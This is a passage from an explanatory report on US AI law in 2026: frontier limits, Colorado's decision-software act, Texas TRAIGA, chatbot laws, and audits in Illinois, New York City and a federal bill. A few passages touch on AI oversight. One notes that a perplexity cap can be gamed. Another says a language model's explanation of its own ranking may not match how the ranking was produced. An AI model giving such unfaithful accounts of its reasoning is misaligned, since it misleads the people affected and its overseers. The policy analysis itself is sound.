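Some developers have also called for limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

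Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

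Perplexity would have advantages over training compute as a legal limit. It measures the model itself rather than the resources used to train it, so developers could not avoid the limit by training more efficiently. Engineers can also track it during training. A rule might require a developer to pause training at a given perplexity until someone had approved its safeguards.

Kaplan replied four days later with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable that way. A company might game the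 measure simply by leaving out training data that resembles the test passages. Keeping the passages secret would make this harder, but then outsiders could not check the result.

Voluntary limits also need every important competitor to take part. White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, as saying that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind." Newsweek reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argued that industry standards were a good first step but not enough, and that governments would need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027. Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a waiting period like SB 27's.

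### Vague standards and arbitrary numbers

Critics of the earlier bills could fairly ask how a developer was supposed to know when a risk became unreasonable. Courts have applied similar standards to doctors, engineers and carmakers for a long time. One well-known American test, from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand, treats a company as careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L):

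B < P × L

Suppose a stronger filter would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of a pandemic that would do $1 trillion in damage. If it lowers that chance by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $100 million, and leaving it out is careless. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000, it is worth only $10 million, and leaving it out is acceptable. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten. Carmakers have decades of accident records, but a court judging a frontier model would have mostly laboratory tests and conflicting expert opinions.

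This makes the standard uncertain, but a developer that ran no tests or ignored alarming results would still violate it, and those may be the cases that matter most. Legislators have nonetheless moved away from the standard, and Colorado dropped a duty of reasonable care from its use-based law in 2026.

SB 27's 40% cap is clear, but it doesn't distinguish safe research from dangerous research, or a careful company from a reckless one. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, approved of AB 1 but worried about caps on a fraction of computing, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both bills based on what he had heard of them. AB 1's emergency orders avoid both a fixed number and a long lawsuit, but they rely on an agency's judgement.

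### Open models and small firms

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and anyone can strip out the safeguards. SB 1047 therefore defined a full shutdown as stopping only the copies the developer controlled. But the bill would also have required developers to consider what people might do to a model after release. A company that sold access through its own servers could have relied on filters and on banning suspicious users, while one that released the weights would have had to show that even an altered copy posed no unreasonable risk.

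The bill would thus have been harder on open models once they became capable enough to be dangerous, and it could have left researchers and small businesses with fewer free models. But this difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk. Both bills gave developers some protection. SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. New York's bill, in addition to the "probable consequence" test described earlier, excused a developer that could not reasonably have prevented what another person did with its model.

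The bills posed less of a direct threat to small firms. SB 1047 would have covered a model that a start-up trained from scratch only if the training took $100 million of computing, and SB 27's spending threshold is far higher. AB 1 would affect smaller developers, since some of its duties apply to every developer above its computing threshold. The opposite complaint is that such laws protect the leading companies from competition. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies the new bills would hold back, which is clearly true of SB 27.

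### One state and a national industry

The RAISE Act would still have covered a developer that moved its offices to Texas, unless the developer also gave up its New York customers. Limits on research are easier to avoid because a company can run experiments in almost any data centre. A developer under SB 27 could move its research out of California and argue that the state had no authority over that research.

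If the limits worked, one state would be setting the pace of a national industry. Lifland and colleagues think that, on a quite optimistic view, SB 27 might gain a year or so for safety research and for federal and international rules. Competitors outside California's reach could use that year to catch up, so the benefit depends partly on how far ahead the covered companies are. If a less careful developer took the lead, the delay could make matters worse. Supporters reply that waiting for Congress also carries risks. Mowshowitz no longer considers it credible to leave the matter to a federal bill, though he would not have endorsed SB 27 a year earlier, when automated AI research seemed further away.

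Federal politicians have considered limits as strict as California's. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating in September whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would answer the objection to a single state acting alone, and it would have a national official judge the risk. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described a separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

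## Use-based laws: covered decisions and duties

Whether a frontier statute covers a company depends on the company's revenue and the number of computing operations used to train its models. Under a use-based law, the company has to look at what each piece of software does, regardless of the model's size.

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to a decision that falls in a listed domain, concerns a particular person, and depends enough on software. Most disputes are about how much the decision must depend on software for the law to apply.

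### Which decisions Colorado covers

The Colorado General Assembly listed seven domains: education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services, including public benefits. A decision counts if it affects a person's access to one of these, or their eligibility, selection or pay. It can also count if it sets a price or other terms that effectively shut the person out. For example, charging a tenant twice the usual deposit would probably count if the tenant could not afford it, but charging $40 extra probably would not.

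The act is narrower than its list of seven domains suggests, because it mostly defers to other law in two of them, health care and insurance. Colorado hospitals and clinics subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act, except when they hire people or decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance business.

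The act also excludes advertising, content moderation, fraud prevention and routine scheduling, as well as software that only summarizes or organizes information for a person to read. The exclusion for summaries is harder to apply to a language model than to a database, because a model that condenses a ten-page job application into a paragraph determines what the recruiter sees. The act covers such a tool only if it produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A summary that lists an applicant's past jobs is probably outside the act, but one that calls the applicant "a weak communicator" looks like an inference.

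### "Materially influence"

Under Colorado law, software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. People outside the company cannot easily tell whether a score affected an outcome. The rules therefore presume that an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process." The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of how the recruiter reached the decision, such as the other material the recruiter considered, the time available and the recruiter's power to overrule the program.

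Business groups object to both the test and the presumption. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argues that "non-de minimis" is a much lower threshold than California's, whose rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that software does not meet California's threshold if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with any other relevant information, and can change the decision. A California business can therefore fall outside the rules by adding such a reviewer, while a Colorado business that does the same may still be covered because the reviewer saw the software's output.

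In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) criticized an October draft that also made the presumption depend on whether the output was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw said this confuses correlation with causation, and a program's agreement with a rejection is indeed weak evidence that the program caused it. If a recruiter rejects 80% of applicants, and a program that works on unrelated grounds also recommends rejecting 80%, the program will still have recommended rejection for about 80% of the people the recruiter turned down.

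But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has it. A rejected applicant cannot know whether the recruiter spent ten minutes on the application or ten seconds. An employer that wants to avoid the presumption could have recruiters record their own decision before they see the score. Doing so would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save, which suggests that the software usually does influence decisions.

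### The 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado's earlier act, SB 24-205, mainly addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition includes impact, it can be unlawful for a hiring program to pass 50% of men and 30% of women, even if nobody intended the difference and the program never sees an applicant's sex.

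Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination of this kind. Byte Back (2026) describes the act as the country's first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty. Deployers would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments documenting the system's purpose, data, performance and potential for discrimination. A company that did all this would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

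| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How much the software must matter | It helps make the decision and could change the outcome | It is more than a trivial factor and does affect the outcome |
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and after a substantial change to the system | No |
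| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Several pressures led to the replacement. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation and technology companies' fear that the 2024 act would deter firms from doing business in Colorado. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the act as "excessive State regulation", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The xAI lawsuit followed in April, and a federal court had blocked enforcement by the end of that month, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

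The lawsuit probably sped up the change more than it caused it. The Colorado House Democrats credit many of the new law's provisions to a task force the governor convened. The task force had been working for six months when the House passed the bill, so it started well before the suit.

The 2026 act keeps most of the affected person's rights but drops the company's duty to look for discrimination. A company no longer has to check whether its hiring program passes, for example, 50% of men and 30% of women. Discrimination remains illegal under older state and federal law, and the new act makes clear that using software does not excuse it.

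### What developers and deployers must do

A developer of a covered tool must give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it (as far as the developer knows them), its known limitations, and instructions for using and monitoring it. The developer must also supply whatever else the deployer reasonably needs to explain an adverse decision, and must tell deployers within a reasonable time about any update likely to change the tool's results.

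The deployer deals with the person affected by the decision. Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier example is hiring store managers and has 500 applicants. The program misread one applicant's seven years of management experience as seven months and ranked that applicant 200th.

The act sets some of the deadlines that follow. Others come from the first draft of the rules, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), and the final rules may differ in detail. If the applicant always replies on the same day and the chain always waits as long as it can, the case runs like this:

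| Date | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The applicant applies through a web page with a prominent notice that software will influence the decision | Before the chain uses the program (act) |
| 8 February | The recruiter invites the top twenty and rejects the rest | None |
| 10 March | The chain explains the decision, the program's role and the applicant's rights | 30 days after the decision (act) |
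| 10 March | The applicant follows a link to the program's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used, then asks for the data itself | Immediately online, or ten business days by email (August draft) |
| 24 April | The chain sends the data, and the applicant asks for a correction and a human review | 45 days after the request (August draft) |
| 4 May | The chain confirms that it has received the request for review | 10 days (August draft) |
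| 8 June | The chain reports the result of the correction and the review | 45 days (August draft) |
| 8 February 2030 | The chain may discard its records of the decision | At least three years after the decision (act) |

The process takes 120 days after the rejection, and by then somebody else will usually have the job. The August draft would have required companies to suspend an adverse decision during a review "where possible". Suspension makes sense for an eviction or a cancelled benefit, but a shop that needs a manager is unlikely to keep the job open for months. The process may help a job applicant mainly by keeping the wrong data from hurting their next application to the same chain.

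The applicant can correct the seven months but not the score, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. However, under the August draft, reconsidering a decision means repeating the process with the corrected data, so the score would still change.

Human review is a more demanding duty. The reviewer needs training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the program's output. The August draft added that the reviewer should, where feasible, not be the person who made the original decision, and that no decision software may assist the review. But it allowed some reviews to be quite limited. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below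 the cutoff.

The chain must offer a review only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The August draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, and gave housing as its example. A management job does not clearly fall into that category. The chain could argue that it makes no sense to review 480 rejections by hand after filling the posts, but under the draft it would have to prove this with specific evidence.

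Explaining the decision may be the hardest duty to meet when a language model produced the ranking. The draft required deployers to give the principal reasons, and a reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough. A deployer that could not explain those reasons accurately would have violated the act. A scoring formula shows which variable lowered the applicant's score the most. A language model asked to explain its ranking will produce a plausible answer, but that answer may not match what produced the ranking. A cautious employer might therefore choose a simpler program, or use the model to extract facts from each application and then rank the applicants with a fixed formula.

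### Texas: bans that depend on intent

Texas took a different approach with TRAIGA. The act gives a rejected applicant no right to an explanation. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class;
- with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution.

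A further ban covers developing or distributing systems with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also covers systems intentionally made to hold sexual conversations while posing as a child. Government bodies also may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them worse for it. They face limits on identifying people from biometric data without consent, and must tell members of the public when they are dealing with an AI system.

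Under TRAIGA, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show an intent to discriminate. If a Texas employer's program passes 50% of men and 30% of women, those figures alone do not establish a violation. The employer would violate the act if it saw the figures, knew that the gap had nothing to do with the job, and kept the program because it preferred to hire men, but someone would have to prove those facts.

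"Sole intent" is narrower still. If a police department buys a surveillance system both to catch burglars and to discourage lawful protests, the ban on impairing constitutional rights, read literally, would not apply because the department has two aims. The Constitution still would.

This design puts almost no burden on an honest business, since it does not require ordinary private employers to carry out notices, assessments or reviews. It also does little against unintentional discrimination.

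### Companion chatbots

Other laws regulate one kind of product. Lawmakers began targeting companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, after parents blamed them for teenagers' suicides. A conversation with a companion chatbot involves no consequential decision, so a law like SB 26-189 does not apply to it.

Colorado passed a separate act on chatbots in May 2026, HB 26-1263, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* summarizes the duties of a chatbot's operator. The operator must estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, and protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. It must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and may not present the chatbot's answers as equivalent to those of a licensed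 professional. It must also report to the attorney general every year, including on how well its safeguards work.

These duties extend beyond products sold as companions. The August draft treated a chatbot as accessible to the general public whether it was free, paid or required sign-up, so it would cover the big general-purpose chatbots. There are exemptions for customer-service bots that stick to a narrow topic, tools designed and marketed mainly for business, and video-game characters that talk only about the game.

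The draft also called for a scientifically validated method of measuring suicidal thoughts, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to question patients. Where the act refers to a continuous interaction, the draft counted conversations across several threads or chatbot characters as one, so a teenager would not reset the interaction by closing one chat and opening another.

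California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and depends more than Colorado's on what the operator knows. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Colorado's age estimate is meant to reach children who do not give their age, but it also makes the operator infer personal information about every adult user.

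### Connecticut's mixture

Connecticut's SB 5 combines several of these approaches in one act and adds the kind of whistleblower protection found in frontier laws. Its parts apply on different legal grounds. The chatbot provisions depend on the product, the synthetic content provisions depend on what a system generates, and the whistleblower provisions depend on who the employer is.

The duty to disclose AI's role in layoffs has the most unusual trigger, because it depends on why jobs are cut rather than on how workers are chosen. It took effect on 1 October 2026, as Mills reported, and applies to notices under the federal WARN Act, which generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A company that dismisses 150 call-centre workers because a chatbot now answers the phones would have to disclose this, even if managers chose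 all the workers themselves. Colorado's law would cover a program that scored workers to decide who would go, whatever the reason for the layoff.

The Connecticut duty requires companies to disclose information but gives workers no new right to their jobs. Companies rarely cut staff for only one reason, which weakens the duty. If a company's sales fall by 10% and it expects software to do some of the remaining work, it has some room to decide how to describe the layoff.

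### The cost to ordinary businesses

Colorado's law applies to any employer, landlord or lender in the state that uses a covered tool, while a frontier statute applies to perhaps a dozen companies. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law has no exemption for small organizations or nonprofits. California's rules apply only to businesses that have about $28 million in yearly revenue, handle the personal information of 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing that information.

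The 2024 act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but only from the risk programme, the impact assessment and a public statement about their systems. Colorado has since dropped the first two requirements for everyone, so the loss of the exemption affects a small landlord less than it might seem.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned in July that the act could cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity". In October, Crenshaw commented more specifically that the draft rules required deployers to name every source of personal data, including the sources behind a data broker, while the act mentions only "types, categories, and sources". A company that buys a score from a vendor may not know where the vendor's data came from. Businesses also have little time to prepare, since the final rules came out six weeks before the act takes effect.

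The cost of complying with these duties is largely unknown. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and asked for one. The act's only figure is for the government's own expenses, which it puts at $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first year, assuming the department needs 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

The cost of human reviews depends on how many rejected applicants ask for one and how long each review takes. Suppose a large employer rejects 10,000 scored applicants a year and sends the explanations automatically. If 2% ask for a review and each takes an hour at $50, the reviews cost $10,000. If 10% ask and each takes three hours, they cost $150,000. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer. Fixed costs matter more for small firms. If legal advice and new notices cost $15,000, that is $1.50 per rejection for this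 employer but $300 for a landlord who turns down 50 tenants a year. The landlord might reasonably go back to reading applications without software, which is not necessarily fairer.

### The case for the burden

Supporters answer that these are the areas where software already harms people. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes a sponsor who argued that people who lose a home, a job or health care because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision".

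In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over recruiting software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants, according to the federal employment commission. The case came to light because one of them applied again with a later birth date and got an interview.

Age discrimination was already illegal, but the existing law worked in this case only because an applicant happened to run an experiment. Colorado's August draft would have required the company to disclose any factor that led to an automatic denial, so it would have had to either admit that it rejected applicants because of their age or lie. Texas's ban would also apply, because someone deliberately wrote the age limits into the software.

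Both laws miss the kind of problem that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2019. American health systems used a program to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

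Nobody needed to intend that result, so a ban on intentional discrimination like Texas's would not have helped. Individual explanations would not have revealed much either, because each patient could have received an accurate statement that the program had predicted low costs. The problem appears only when someone compares thousands of patients. The impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 act were meant to find patterns like this in the decisions they covered, and the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools have the same purpose. Colorado gave up the more expensive part of its law, which was also the part best suited to finding unintended discrimination.

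Consumer groups think the remaining duties are too easy to escape. EPIC, a privacy organization, said at the attorney general's hearing in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The Chamber made the opposite complaint that month, saying the draft went beyond the act.

### What the maker of the underlying model owes

Use-based laws require fairly little of a company that only trains the underlying model. In Colorado, a company that sells a version of its model for screening job applicants must provide the documents described above, and updating the model's parameters can require a notice. A laboratory that replaces its models every few months would need to track which customers use them for hiring. It may give notice through public release notes if it also tells each deployer directly that the notes have been published.

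Products that involve several companies complicate this. The August draft gave the example of a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. That company would have to obtain any documents the model's maker had produced under the act and pass them on. If the maker never intended its model for such decisions, there may be no such documents, and the application company would then have to describe the limitations of a model it did not train.

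The maker of a general chatbot can stay outside the act by formally ruling out its use for consequential decisions. The definition of ADMT excludes technology that answers questions or generates content if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits them. If a manager ignores the policy, pastes 40 applications into the chatbot and asks for the best five, the manager intends to use it for a consequential decision, so the exclusion probably no longer applies and the manager's employer becomes a deployer. The maker still owes no documents because it did not sell the chatbot for that purpose, so the employer has to explain the ranking without the maker's help.

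Chatbot laws impose more duties on model developers, because the largest AI companies run their own chatbots. For those products, the company that trained the model is also the operator, so every duty in Colorado's chatbot act applies to it directly. The August draft also treated a company as making a chatbot service publicly available if it developed the service and licensed it to a third party. Texas's bans apply to developers as well as deployers, but a company that trains a general-purpose model for ordinary commercial reasons lacks the forbidden intent, even if some of its users have it.

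## Audits and whistleblowers

A rejected applicant in Colorado can demand an explanation but can do little to check whether it is true. Frontier developers' published frameworks and reports are also hard to check, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company. The people who can see it are the company's own staff and, if the company has to let them in, outside auditors. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. California and Illinois protect some employees who report dangers.

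### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

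The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired such specialists could probably qualify. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, so a developer cannot use a firm that it partly owns or pay a bonus for a clean report. These rules do not clearly stop a developer from hiring a firm that also sells it consulting work. They also do not stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, because the developer chooses the auditor and no state office licenses auditors.

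The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Illinois act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. "Materials" would cover test logs and the minutes of a release meeting, but the act has no explicit provision for interviews with staff or direct use of the model. A developer could therefore argue that it does not have to let the auditor rerun a safety test.

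In the report, the auditor must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its commitments;
- the audit's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act entitles them only to the version the developer has redacted. The attorney general might obtain the full text in an investigation. Legislators seem to have expected officials to hold unredacted audit reports sometimes, because they exempted such reports from the public records law.

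The audit also covers only the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. It does not cover the duties to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. If a developer hid a critical safety incident from the state, the auditor would have to mention it only if the developer had also broken a duty in the audited section, for example by ignoring the incident procedure in its own framework.

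### Compliance or safety

An auditor can check compliance without deciding whether a model is safe. In the earlier example, the developer promised that its biological weapons filters would stop 99% of attempts, and in testing they stopped 99.4%. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the records support the result, and that the right person approved the release. The auditor does not have to ask whether 99% is enough or whether the testers were skilled at getting past filters.

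If the company had lowered its promise to 90%, published its reasons on time and released the model with filters that stopped 95% of attempts, its audit report could have been clean. A competitor that promised 99.9% and reached 99.8% would have a deviation to explain, even though its filters let through 25 times fewer attempts (0.2% instead of 5%). Readers therefore can't use the audits to rank companies by safety, and a company that wants a clean report has another reason to promise less.

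The audit is still useful because researchers such as Zhu can compare the published versions of a framework but cannot see whether staff follow it. An auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a company skipped a test or overruled the person who was supposed to approve a release. Auditors assessing internal controls also have some room to judge their quality, and could report, for example, that a safety officer has no power to delay anything.

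### Licensed verification organizations

Federal legislators have also proposed outside safety assessments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have made large frontier developers hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) every six months. The IVO would have checked compliance and assessed whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

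In July the two representatives introduced a separate bill developed from that draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, in wording that closely follows Illinois's but adds access to personnel and systems. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by an IVO.

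To get a licence from the Commerce Department, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its benchmarks and methods for approval. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to assess whether the fixes were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's use.

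The IVO's standard would be more lenient than it sounds. The precautions would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighted by probability and size. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. It would pass even if the developer had declined to spend $20 million on a filter that would halve the risk, preventing $500 million in expected damage. Under the Hand formula, omitting the filter would be negligent because it costs less than the expected damage it would prevent.

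An IVO would have mixed incentives. It would have reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer would choose the IVO, and the bill would protect the IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The bill also orders a yearly government study of whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are. This is sensible because few organizations can test frontier models without relying on the industry for money or access.

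LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill has not advanced past committee. Virginia legislators considered a licensing system for IVOs but instead passed SB 384, which only directs a state commission to study the idea.

California chose a voluntary system. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. A company might do so anyway because, if it were sued over harm, a court could consider an audit that met the state's standards, although the audit would not settle the case.

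A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling any audit the law covers, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act assessment (proposed) | California SB 813 |
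|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Main question | Has the developer followed its framework and met its publication duties? | Are its precautions adequate? | Depends on the engagement |
| Who may do it | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | An organization with a federal licence | An auditor that applies for state designation |
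| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months | No set frequency |
| What officials receive | The redacted report | The full report | A yearly report on the IVO's methods and independence |

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws and the Illinois audit, according to MLex (2026). BSA, a software trade association, objected that California was creating an audit system while standards were still developing elsewhere. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Illinois, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but no comparable ones exist for judging whether a company has tested a model properly. California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so they could help fill this gap.

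### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

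impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software selects 200 of them:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |

The software selects 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of Black and 50% of white applicants, so the ratios for sex alone and race alone are all 1, and the gap appears only when sex and race are combined. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

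American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers, since a program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 with a large enough sample.

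Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been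 fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the city's checks were weak. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools in the period under review. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% did not reach the department.

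Two complaints in a city with millions of workers are weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know was used, and even those who know about it can't calculate an impact ratio from a single rejection.

### What Illinois avoids and what it shares

Illinois avoids the worst of the coverage problem. A developer's duties do not depend on how much weight a manager gave a score. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so a missing audit from any company on the state's published list would be obvious. A company could still wrongly claim that its models fall below the computing threshold, but it could not go unnoticed among thousands of employers, as a business in New York City can.

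Illinois officials also do not have to wait for a complaint, because every developer must send them its redacted report. The findings can have greater legal consequences, too. A New York City employer can lawfully publish a poor ratio, but an Illinois developer violates the act if it departs from its framework, so an auditor's report of a material deviation may give the attorney general the basis for a case.

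Illinois and New York City both prohibit obvious financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but both let the company choose and pay its auditor. This weakness may do more damage in Illinois, where the auditor has more discretion. Two competent auditors with the same hiring data should calculate the same impact ratio, but they could easily disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a promise to use appropriate safeguards.

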